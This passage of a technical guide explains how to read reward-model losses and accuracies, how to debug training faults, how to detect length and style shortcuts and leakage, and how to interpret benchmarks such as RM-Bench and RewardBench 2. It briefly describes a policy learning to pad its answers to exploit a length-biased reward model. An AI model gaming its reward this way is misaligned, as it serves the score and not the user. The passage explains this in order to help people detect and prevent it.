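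The choice of held-out pairs also affects when overfitting becomes visible. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), which covers reward models for music, first trained on labels from an AI. The loss on held-out pairs with AI labels stayed stable while the loss on real preferences rose substantially. Label smoothing made it easier to choose a good checkpoint. After further training on real preferences, accuracy on musical quality was 77.8% with smoothing and 75.2% without.

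### Results by task and difficulty

The overall loss is the average of the losses for each group of pairs, weighted by group size. If 80% of the pairs are chat with a loss of 0.55 and 20% are code with a loss of 0.80, the overall loss is 0.60. This is below 0.69, the loss from always guessing 50%, even though the model does worse than that guess on code. Rescaling the reward differences separately for each group would show whether the model is overconfident on code pairs or can't rank them.

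Differences in difficulty can be just as large. Peng and colleagues tested several reward models on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs test whether a model can ignore length and style:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 93.9% | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
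| ArmoRM-8B | 90.4% | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| WildReward-8B | 86.0% | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The models' order on the hard pairs is the reverse of their order on RewardBench. The two largest models, both from 2024, did worse than chance on the hard pairs, so a model with high average accuracy can still tend to rank a group of pairs backwards.

A few bad labels can also sharply lower accuracy on one group of pairs and leave others almost unchanged. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the dataset, that came from users complaining when a model rightly refused a dangerous request. Without this correction, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on pairs where refusing was right and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on pairs where answering was right. Its accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by at most one percentage point.

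The strength of the labelers' preference or their level of agreement is a better guide than the size of Δ for splitting pairs by difficulty. Grouping by the size of Δ is useful for checking calibration, but it would classify a pair as easy even when the model is confidently wrong about it.

### How much of a difference is noise

The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n independent pairs is √(a(1 − a)/n). Near 50% accuracy, this is 2.2 percentage points for 500 pairs and 1.1 for 2,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured accuracy of 70% on 500 pairs has an interval of about 66% to 74%.

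The sampling error in the loss also depends on the scale of the scores. With 500 pairs, it is 0.004 for the timid model in the first table, 0.017 for the calibrated one and 0.10 for the overconfident one. Overconfident models have noisy losses because a few more or fewer mistakes change the average a lot.

Comparing two models on the same pairs is more precise than comparing them on separate samples. Suppose one model gets 70% of 2,000 pairs right and another gets 72%. With separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so the gap could well be due to chance. If both models were tested on the same pairs and disagreed on 10% of them, the standard error would be 0.7 points and the improvement would probably be real.

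The error formulas assume that pairs are independent. The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine completions share one prompt, and each completion appears in eight of them, so they contain much less information than 36 independent pairs. Resampling whole prompts gives a more accurate error estimate.

Splitting the results also makes each estimate less precise. With 2,000 pairs divided equally among ten tasks, the standard error for each task is about 3.5 points. Even if nothing is wrong, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten results will fall outside its 95% interval. A surprising result for one task is a reason to collect more pairs for it before changing the model.

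### Common patterns

The table assumes the plain pairwise loss with natural logarithms. Accuracy and mean Δ are measured on held-out pairs.

| Training loss | Held-out loss | Accuracy | Mean Δ | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0.69 | Near 0.69 | Near 50% | Near 0 | The model has learned almost nothing, for one of several possible reasons |
| Slightly below 0.69 | Slightly below 0.69 | Well above 50% | Small and positive | The model is timid if the best scale factor is well above 1; if it is near 1, the labels are probably noisy |
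| Falling | Falling | Rising | Growing | Training is working |
| Steady | Steady, near the noise floor | Steady | Steady | The labels may not allow much improvement |
| Falling | Rising | Steady | Growing | The model is becoming overconfident; rescale the scores or stop earlier |
| Falling, with a drop at each new epoch | Rising, even after rescaling | Falling | Growing only on training pairs | The model is memorising; return to an earlier checkpoint |
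| Low | Above 0.69 | Near 50% | Near 0, with large positive and negative values | What the model learned doesn't carry over to the held-out pairs |
| Low | Well above 0.69 | Well below 50% | Negative | The held-out labels are reversed, or the model relies on a cue that points the wrong way there |
| Very low | Below the noise floor | Higher than the labels should allow | Large | The held-out pairs overlap with the training data, their format reveals the label, or the noise estimate is wrong |

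## When the loss stays near chance

A held-out loss that stays near 0.693 means the reward model predicts the labels no better than a constant guess of 50%. If its accuracy is also near 50%, its scores contain little usable information about these labels. The loss alone isn't enough to tell whether the cause is the model, the data or the code.

A model can rank most pairs correctly and still have a loss near chance, so accuracy is worth checking too. Rescaling the reward differences shows whether they are just too small, but it misses a rarer case. Suppose Δ is 0.1 on the 80% of pairs that a model orders correctly and −0.4 on the other 20%, so the differences are larger on the pairs it gets wrong. The loss is 0.698, and because the mean Δ is zero, no scale factor can bring it below the chance value of 0.693.

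The result also applies only to the pairs in the held-out set. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a generative reward model. It uses a partly trained version of the model to judge each pair eight times, and keeps the pairs that version gets right between two and six times. These pairs are useful for further training, but on a held-out set chosen this way, that version would look close to chance no matter how well it did on other pairs.

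Nor does a loss near chance show that the labels are random. They may follow a consistent rule that the model has not learned.

### Too few pairs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found this problem with labels that had no noise. The labels came from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The researchers called it the gold reward model and treated its scores as true quality. In each of 100,000 pairs of completions, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

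With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a loss only slightly below chance and were of little use for choosing among completions. With more data, all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not seem to need substantially fewer comparisons to start improving, but Gao and colleagues add that this contradicts some other internal findings and could be an artifact of their set-up.

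A model can also be too small. Two more proxies, with fewer than 3 million parameters, stayed near chance accuracy, and the researchers excluded them from the results.

Label noise can't explain these failures, because the gold model always labels a given pair the same way and the noise floor is zero. Pairs with almost equal gold scores may still have made the task hard, since predicting their labels requires a very accurate copy of the gold model.

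Gao and colleagues also tested whether the proxies needed more updates rather than more data. They compared four epochs on 2,000 pairs with one epoch on 8,000, which gives the same number of updates. The losses are averages over proxies of different sizes.

| Different training pairs | Epochs | Held-out loss | Distance below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 0.009 |
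| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra epochs hardly changed the loss and didn't change the gold score at all, while four times the data helped substantially. For a calibrated model that is equally confident about every pair, a loss of 0.686 corresponds to an accuracy of about 56%, and 0.655 to about 64%.

A gap of 0.007 is easy to miss on a small held-out set. For the same calibrated model, the standard error of the loss is about 0.005 on 500 pairs, so a loss of 0.686 could easily be chance. On 10,000 pairs, the number Gao and colleagues held out, the standard error is about 0.001, so the same loss means the model has clearly learned something.

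They also compared each proxy's held-out loss with the gold score of the completions it picked from 1,000 samples. Proxies with a lower loss tended to pick better completions. The researchers found only "weak evidence" for their guess that two proxies with equal losses would be equally robust to this selection, regardless of their sizes and amounts of data.

A newer paper, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), reports no threshold, though the researchers weren't looking for one. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach with each proxy. For ten of the smallest proxies, a smooth curve explains 99.2% of the variation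 in this peak reward. The spacing of the ten suggests that about three were trained on roughly 2,000 pairs or fewer. If the peak reward had been flat across those three and then followed the curve's shape, the figure would have been about 96%.

This evidence is only indirect, because Aouad and colleagues don't report the held-out loss at each data size. The curve also fits less closely for the 4-billion-parameter proxies (97.2%) and for the smallest proxies trained on noisy labels (95.1%), so a flat stretch could more easily be present in those cases. With their smallest dataset, the model received a single update on pairs from two prompts, which is a poor test of what 600 varied pairs could do. The 2,000 figure probably depends on the backbone and the data, so it is better to treat it as a warning about small datasets than as a fixed requirement.

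*GFRIEND* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that reward models need a fixed number of training pairs. On some benchmarks, its generative reward model, trained on about 3,000 pairs, matched or beat public models trained on the full dataset. A modern language model can already judge text to some extent, so it may need fewer pairs to do better than chance. However, a model with a new scalar head still has to learn to express that judgement as a score.

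Later results on repeated epochs are mixed. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained models with the pairwise loss on human preferences covering 5,323 prompts. Two epochs gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, while three gave the best score on RewardBench 2, mainly because the model got better at detecting responses that stray from the prompt. *Command A* (2025) reports that performance collapsed during a second epoch. An extra epoch is easy to try, but neither result suggests it can replace new pairs.

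### Why similar completions get weak updates

The loss on some pairs can stay near chance even in a large dataset because the two completions are almost the same. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programs that are meant to find the largest prime factor of n. The programs differ by one letter, so the correct one checks whether each divisor j is prime, while the other checks whether n is prime.

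The problem comes from the gradient. Because the head is linear, the reward difference is Δ = w · (h_c − h_r), where w stands for the head's weights and h_c and h_r are the last token's hidden states for the chosen and rejected completions. The size of the head's gradient for one pair is therefore

(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h_c − h_r‖

The size of the head's gradient for a pair is the product of two factors. The first is the gradient weight from the derivation of the loss, which is large when the model gets the pair wrong. The second is the distance between the two hidden states. If the model is equally wrong about two pairs, but the hidden states in one are ten times closer together, the head's gradient for that pair is ten times smaller.

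For the whole network, Xie and colleagues derive an upper limit:

‖gradient‖ ≤ (1 − σ(Δ)) × k × ‖h_c − h_r‖, where k = √(1 + (L‖w‖)²)

This requires assuming that when the backbone's weights change, the changes in the two hidden states differ by at most L times the distance between those states. That seems reasonable for programs that differ by one letter, but two unrelated texts could have similar hidden states that change quite differently. The limit also doesn't prove that pairs with distant hidden states get large updates.

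The measurements support the link, however. Among pairs with nearly the same Δ, the gradient grew with distance. Distance also correlated with the size of the gradient before multiplying by 1 − σ(Δ). The correlation was 0.93 for Gemma 2B. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training.

When h_c and h_r are close together, the change in Δ shrinks more than the gradient does. Suppose plain gradient descent with learning rate η updates only the head, using one pair. The weights move by η(1 − σ(Δ))(h_c − h_r), which increases Δ by η(1 − σ(Δ))‖h_c − h_r‖². If h_c and h_r are a tenth as far apart, the update changes Δ by only a hundredth as much. The loss on such pairs can stay near 0.693 long after the model has learned the others. Training datasets increasingly include these pairs on purpose. For example, one of the datasets in *RightDiff* pairs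 working programs with copies that contain a deliberate bug.

Xie and colleagues' solution, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε)

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the average distance is 10, a pair at distance 2 gets a weight of 5 and a pair at distance 20 gets a weight of 0.5. The head's gradients for the two pairs then depend only on how wrong the model is.

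NormBT's weights change the loss at chance, so a NormBT loss can't be compared with 0.693. For example, if two pairs have distances of 2 and 18 and μ = 10, their weights are 5 and 0.56, and a model that scores both responses in each pair equally has an average loss of 1.93. Developers who use NormBT should also log the plain loss.

Xie and colleagues trained two backbones on two sets of 80,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench:

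| Backbone and training data | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.2 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.7 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

(For the second row, the paper prints a plain-loss average of 75.2, but its four category scores average 74.7.)

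The largest gains were in reasoning, where the completions are closest together. With five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, NormBT improved the reasoning score by 5.2 points (±2.1) and the average score by 1.5 (±0.6). It also picked better completions in best-of-n sampling, as scored by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Without the running average, the average score for Gemma 2B on Unified-Feedback fell to 67.8, below the plain loss's score.

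NormBT has only been shown to improve models that were already well above chance, so it may not help one that has learned nothing. It didn't help Gemma 2B with RewardBench's hard chat pairs, where accuracy was about 40% with either loss. NormBT also gives more weight to pairs of nearly identical responses with arbitrary labels, and Xie and colleagues had removed pairs with identical ratings. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, whereas many developers use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. Adam cancels a change in the overall scale of the loss but not an imbalance between pairs in the same batch, so NormBT might still help, but this needs testing.

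### Tests for faults in the code

Faults in the code take less work to find than faults in the data, so it makes sense to rule them out first. The first test is to train repeatedly on the same 32 pairs, using the plain loss with dropout switched off. A working model should memorise them within a few hundred updates and bring the training loss close to zero. This result shows that the gradients reach the weights and that the optimizer works, but not that the labels are right, because a model with thousands of numbers in its hidden state can memorise 32 random labels just as easily.

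If the loss stops above zero, its value can help identify the cause. A loss of exactly 0.693 at every update means that the two scores are always equal. The code may be scoring the same completion twice, or reading the score from a token in the prompt, which comes before either completion. If only some pairs contain identical completions, the loss stops at 0.693 times the fraction of pairs that do, which is 0.022 for one pair in 32 and 0.173 for eight in 32. If one pair appears twice among the 32 with opposite labels, the loss stops at 0.043.

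Runs that use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added weights and freezes the rest, also need a check that the score head was trained and saved. According to the documentation for the *reward trainer* in TRL, a popular training library, users should list the score head among the modules to save. Otherwise, training may leave the head at its random starting values, or the saved model may load with a new random head. In the second case, the training log looks normal but the held-out loss is near chance after loading.

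The next check is to print the position and text of the scored token for a few completions. It should be the end marker or the last real token. Nikulkov found that scores read partway through a completion are close to noise, so reading the wrong token can look like a failure to learn.

Padding errors are a common cause of a loss that stays near chance. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TRL uses the end marker instead, which can make the code read the score one token too early. *Command A* pads on the left so that the end markers line up, while Aouad and colleagues pad on the right and read the last token that isn't padding. Either works if the rest of the code expects it. You can check the padding by scoring a short completion alone and then in a batch with a much longer one. The two scores should match apart from rounding.

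Truncation and formatting can be checked by converting the tokens of about 20 pairs back into text and reading them. If a long prompt fills the length limit, truncating from the end removes both completions and leaves two identical inputs. Such a pair has a loss of 0.693 and no gradient. If 60% of pairs are like this and the loss on the others is 0.55, the overall loss is 0.636.

Some libraries discard long examples instead. EasyDeL's *reward config* filters out sequences above a limit, 1,024 tokens by default. This avoids identical inputs but can leave far fewer pairs than the developers think they have. Counting the remaining pairs and the pairs with identical inputs can reveal both problems.

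Swapped labels are easiest to recognise when accuracy is well below 50%. On 500 pairs, 35% is too low to be chance, though 46% could be. If only the held-out labels are swapped, the training loss falls normally while held-out accuracy drops. If the loss function subtracts the scores in the wrong order, the logged loss still falls, but accuracy drops on both the training and held-out pairs.

If every label in both sets is swapped, the loss and accuracy look normal, but the model learns to prefer the worse completion. Reading its highest-scoring completions or scoring the pairs with a published reward model should reveal this.

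Swapping only some of the labels looks like noise. A model that would be 75% accurate with correct labels appears 62.5% accurate if a quarter of the held-out labels are swapped, and 50% accurate if half are. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) points out that preference data comes from many sources. Some may list the preferred completion first and others second. Measuring accuracy separately for each source would reveal this, for example by showing 30% on one and 70% on the rest.

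### Tests of the data and the settings

If the code passes these checks, the next test is to train the model on pairs of obviously different completions. One easy set pairs each completion with a copy whose words are shuffled. Another pairs each completion with one written for a different prompt. A few thousand pairs should be enough to bring held-out accuracy on the shuffled text close to 100%.

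If the model can tell real completions from scrambled text but not from mismatched completions, the prompt is probably not reaching the model. If it memorised 32 pairs but can't detect scrambled text on new prompts, the learning rate may be unsuitable, or the code that measures the held-out loss may be faulty. If it succeeds on both easy sets but stays near chance on the real pairs, those pairs are probably too few, too similar or too noisy. Pairs in which labelers marked one completion as significantly better are a useful test of intermediate difficulty.

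The next step is to change the learning rate by factors of three and ten in both directions. Aouad and colleagues found that training worked from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ when they updated all the weights. TRL's higher default for reward models, 10⁻⁴, may suit LoRA better than full training. If accuracy and the reward differences grow when the learning rate is raised, the original rate was too low. This is most likely with small datasets, which give few updates per epoch. If the loss jumps well above 0.693 and then stays flat, a lower rate may fix it. If nothing changes across the range, the learning rate isn't the problem.

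Training separate models on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the pairs, then testing them on the same held-out set, can show whether more data would help. A steadily falling loss suggests that more pairs would lower it further. If the curve is flat but the full set has only 2,000 pairs, more may still help, because Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models also barely improved up to that point and then got better. If the curve is still flat at 50,000 pairs, noisy labels or an inadequate backbone are more likely explanations, and trying a larger backbone can help distinguish them. Differences in loss near chance may be only a few thousandths, so each size needs several runs with different random subsets.

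The last check is to compare the loss with the noise floor. It comes last because it requires second labels for some of the pairs, so developers who already have them can do it first. If the floor is 0.44, a loss of 0.66 is only 13% of the way there from chance, and the model still has plenty to learn. If the floor is 0.64, the same loss is 62% of the way there, and better instructions for labelers or clearer pairs would probably help more than another change to the model.

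### An invented case, from log to diagnosis

Suppose a team trains a reward model on 24,000 pairs of replies to customer-support messages. It trains for one epoch in batches of 64 and holds out 2,000 pairs.

| Update | Held-out loss | Accuracy | Mean Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.702 | 50.2% | 0.00 |
| 125 | 0.683 | 53.1% | 0.04 |
| 250 | 0.677 | 54.1% | 0.06 |
| 375 | 0.674 | 54.5% | 0.08 |

The model has learned only a little. Rescaling Δ lowers the final loss by less than 0.001, so the loss isn't near chance just because the score differences are too small. The team suspects that the labels are noisy, because customers' messages are often vague and the replies are similar.

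Before paying for second labels, the team trains on 32 pairs. The loss falls quickly to 0.477 and stops, with an accuracy of 66%. Noisy labels couldn't cause this, since a model can memorise wrong labels. Dividing 0.477 by 0.693, the loss on a tied pair, gives 0.69, or 22 pairs out of 32. This suggests that the two inputs are identical in 22 of the pairs. The accuracy is consistent with this, since 10 correct pairs and 22 ties, with each tie counted as half right, give 21 out of 32.

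The scored token is the end marker, as it should be. But when the team converts the inputs back into text, 22 of the 32 pairs contain only the customer's earlier messages. The code cuts everything after 1,024 tokens before adding the end marker, which removed the replies from these pairs. The same happened to 16,800 of the 24,000 training pairs, so the model effectively trained on 7,200. Its held-out loss was about 0.63 on the intact pairs, and the pairs made identical by the cut raised the average to 0.674.

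The team changes the code to remove the oldest messages first and trains again. The held-out loss falls to 0.600 and accuracy rises to 70%. Two labelers then judge a sample of the pairs and agree 73% of the time. This agreement rate puts the noise floor between 0.37 and 0.44, so label noise does not prevent a lower loss.

To see whether more data would help, the team trains on smaller subsets. The loss is 0.634 with 6,000 pairs and 0.617 with 12,000, so each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.017. At that rate, reaching 0.55 would take about three more doublings, to 192,000 pairs. The team decides to try a larger backbone before ordering more labels.

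## When a low loss misleads

A held-out loss well below 0.693 means the scores predict the labels, but a reward model can predict them from features that have little to do with quality. Labelers often prefer longer answers, for example, so a model that mostly measures length will do well on held-out pairs from the same source, and a policy trained against it will learn to pad its answers.

### How far length alone can go

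Suppose labelers choose the longer completion in 65% of pairs. A rule that always gives the longer completion a 65% chance of winning is right 65% of the time, and its loss is

−0.65 log 0.65 − 0.35 log 0.35 = 0.647

After the team fixed its code, the customer-support model had a loss of 0.600, 0.093 below chance. If its labelers had favoured length this much, the length rule alone would account for half of that difference.

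A preference for longer completions is common. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that chosen completions were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), a reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored 4,000 completions, and its scores rose strongly with length.

The effect of length can also be milder. *PIKA* (2025) examined 5,000 prompts with five completions each. The chosen completions were 7.5% longer on average, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the dominant factor, which seems fair, but a random choice would pick the longest only 20% of the time. The correlation also pools completions from different prompts. Since a reward model's scores can have a different offset for each prompt,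 a correlation calculated within prompts would be more informative.

A better baseline takes account of how much longer one completion is. Logistic regression can fit

P(A beats B) = σ(b × log(length of A / length of B))

to the training pairs, and the held-out pairs then give the baseline's loss. With b = 0.9, a completion twice as long as its rival wins 65% of the time. Developers can add terms for differences in the number of headings, bullet points or apologies. The formula should have no constant term. If the data always list the chosen completion first, a constant lets the regression learn that the first one always wins, and its loss falls to zero.

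Another useful check is to train a reward model on the completions without their prompts. If its loss is close to the full model's, the full model may have learned mostly features that are unrelated to the prompt.

### Testing for shortcuts

A model can beat these baselines and still rely on length, because it may combine length with real signs of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) therefore splits the test pairs by which completion is longer. A rule that always picks the longer completion gets 100% of the pairs with a longer chosen completion right and 0% of the others. If the longer completion is chosen in 65% of pairs, as above, a model that is 70% accurate overall might score 84% on the first group and 44% on the second, which is worse than chance.

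The paper's correction for length brought the two accuracies closer together but slightly lowered overall accuracy. We expect a small drop when a model stops using a shortcut that works on the test pairs.

Length-matched pairs, such as those whose responses differ in length by less than 10%, remove most of the length cue. They need no new labels, but there may be few of them, and they may be harder in other ways.

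Neither test shows whether the reward model is using length as a shortcut, since a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. Rewriting the completions helps because it can change their style without changing their content. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school maths questions, whose answers are right or wrong, and has a language model expand correct answers to an average of 477 words. The paper's standard is that verbosity alone should not make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, which doesn't require the model to ignore length everywhere. This standard seems right because some corrections for length go too far and make the trained policy worse.

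In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on altered inputs, including paraphrases and typos. They also trained reward models to be robust to such changes. When they used these models for alignment, the resulting outputs won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs from alignment with a standard reward model.

Developers can run a similar test on their own pairs by swapping the styles. They rewrite the chosen completion as a short plain answer and the rejected one as a long answer with headings, then check whether the reward model still prefers the chosen one. The same language model should rewrite both, so that differences in style between two language models don't become a new cue. Someone should also read a sample of the rewrites to check that the facts haven't changed.

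### Leakage between training and held-out pairs

Sharing prompts between the training and held-out sets can lower the held-out loss even if no pair appears in both. Suppose a labeler ranks four completions A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a random split holds out only the pair of A and C. The training pairs include A beating B and B beating C, so a model that has memorised them can rank A above C without learning anything about quality. The same inference works for any pair that isn't adjacent in the ranking. The model can only guess on the three adjacent pairs out of six, so its expected accuracy is 75%. With nine completions it would be 89%. Keeping all pairs from the same prompt in one set prevents this.

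Splitting the data by prompt can still leave near-duplicates in both the training and held-out sets, because two prompts may differ by only a few words. If 15% of the held-out pairs have near-copies in the training set and a loss of 0.05, while the rest have a loss of 0.62, the overall loss is 0.53. Searching for long runs of shared words finds many of these copies. Grouping prompts by meaning before splitting also catches reworded ones.

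Prompts from public benchmarks can also leak into training data. The maintainers of RewardBench told Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in their original Skywork data might overlap with the benchmark. Llama 3.1 405B had generated these prompts, and the maintainers suspected that it had been trained on the benchmark's prompts. Test prompts can therefore reach a training set through a language model, without anyone copying them.

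A script that looks for shared runs of 7 to 13 words found overlaps in other datasets as well:

| Training data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Skywork, original | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned | 460 | 445 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |

Scores rose after the Skywork data was cleaned, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences different from the benchmark's. But the gains are about as large as the sampling error, so they don't show whether the overlap helped or hurt. A shared prompt is also less serious than a shared pair, because the completions and the label can differ. The researchers later reached 96.8 with further filtering, and wrote that it was unclear whether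 such high scores reflected overfitting or a better reward signal.

### Pairs that almost any model can separate

If 40% of the held-out pairs are so easy that their loss is 0.02, and the reward model guesses on the rest, the overall loss is 0.42 and the accuracy is 70%. This can happen when a strong language model wrote the chosen completions and a weak one wrote the rejected ones. The reward model then only has to recognise which language model wrote each completion. If the dataset records this, a baseline that uses only the language models' names will show how well that cue alone predicts the preferences.

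Deliberate errors can make pairs easier too. For some of its factual questions, *RewardBench 2* used completions from models told to make subtle mistakes. These planted mistakes were easier for reward models to reject than natural ones. Reward models also gave slightly higher scores to text from the language model they were built on, so the benchmark draws its completions from 20 models.

### RM-Bench

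*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models on small errors and misleading style. One example is a question about Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct answer at 4.48 and a wrong copy, with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", at 4.47. It scored a longer version of the wrong answer at 4.66.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety. For most, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. In chat, the researchers got it to add factual errors, which people checked. For code and maths, they sampled several answers and used tests or known solutions to find a correct one and an incorrect one. In safety, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a dangerous one, and an uncensored model helped write the answers that comply.

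Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026) explains that comparing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The three pairs in which the right answer has the more elaborate style are easy, the three with matching styles are normal, and the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate are hard. A rule that always picks the more elaborate style would get 100% on easy pairs, 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones, so it would average 50%, the same as random guessing.

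In 2024, the best model averaged 70.1%, with 46.6% on hard pairs. It scored 28.4% on hard maths pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs. Results have improved a lot since then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists an average of 83.9% for a generative model with 32 billion parameters and 82.6% for the paper's own scalar model with 8 billion, built on Qwen3. It also reports that another of the paper's models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, leads on all seven benchmarks used, which would put it above both. The generative model must do better than chance on hard pairs, because even with perfect scores on the easy and normal pairs, it would need at least 51.7% on the hard ones to average 83.9%.

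RM-Bench also partly contradicts the earlier evidence that DPO makes weaker reward models. With the same training data, DPO's implicit rewards beat a standard reward model on all four datasets tested, by 2 to 5 points. When computed without the reference policy's probabilities, they did worse than the standard model on all four.

### RewardBench 2

The original *RewardBench* (2024) uses pairs of completions. Most items in its successor have one right completion and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the right one the highest score, so random guessing would get 25% of them right. A model that wins 80% of the comparisons between a right completion and a wrong one could get anywhere from 40% to 80% of these items right. It gets 40% if each mistake falls on a different item, and 80% if it loses all three comparisons on every item it gets wrong.

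The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from real users, which reduces the risk of contamination.

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests for false statements. Two language models had to agree on which completions were accurate.
- Precise instruction following (160) adds a constraint such as avoiding the letter u, which a program can check. All four completions come from the same model, so that their general quality is similar.
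- Math (183) uses majority votes to find likely answers, and people checked every item.
- Safety (450) tests when to comply and when to refuse.
- Focus (495) sets a relevant answer against answers to slightly different questions.
- Ties (102) has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

To do well on Ties, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must exceed the spread among the right answers. With seven right answers and three wrong ones, random scores would meet the first requirement only once in 120 attempts. The overall score is the plain average of the six subsets, so a model with random scores would get about 21%.

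The best models in the 2025 results had different strengths:

| Model | Average | Precise instructions | Math | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 80.5 | 81.1 |

Newer papers don't always use the whole benchmark. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the other subsets to develop its method, so its averages can't be compared with those in the table. Only 60 prompts remain for precise instructions, which gives a standard error of 6.5 points at 50% accuracy.

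### Do the scores predict later use?

There is good evidence that a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it works in best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* had each of 113 reward models pick the best of 16 completions on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the picks was 0.87. However, the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and the completions came from a fairly weak language model. With stronger language models, so many of the 16 completions were correct that the choice of reward model mattered little.

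The experiments also included policies trained with PPO against 17 reward models. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that match the policy | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three trained on flipped preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
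| Five that don't match | 65.6 to 72.9 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

A matching reward model comes from the same model family as the policy, and its training prompts resemble those used in PPO. Among the nine matching models, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had almost no effect on the policy. The mismatched models had some of the highest benchmark scores, and the top scorer improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

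A single correlation across all 17 models would hide this. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the benchmark and the PPO result is 0.72, but it drops to −0.72 without the three models trained on flipped preferences, because the mismatched models score well on the benchmark but produce poor policies. The experiment used one starting policy and kept the best checkpoint from each run, so it provides little evidence about what happens if training continues too long.

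The evidence for other benchmarks is weaker. RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the results of trained policies, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but the comparison included only four reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 doesn't reliably improve results on newer benchmarks. It also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or used very similar training data, so their high scores are far from independent. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between benchmark scores and alignment results to narrow test data and to evaluation methods that differ too much from how people use reward models.

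Benchmarks are still worth running. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model, can expose a badly broken model before a compute-heavy PPO run, and is a reasonable guide for best-of-n sampling. RM-Bench can detect a preference for style that ordinary held-out pairs would miss. But a difference of a few points between two good models is a poor reason to choose one for policy training. *RewardBench 2* recommends using the winning model's recipe, rather than its weights, to train a new reward model from the policy's own model family on prompts like those the policy will see.

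## Using the measurements before and during policy training

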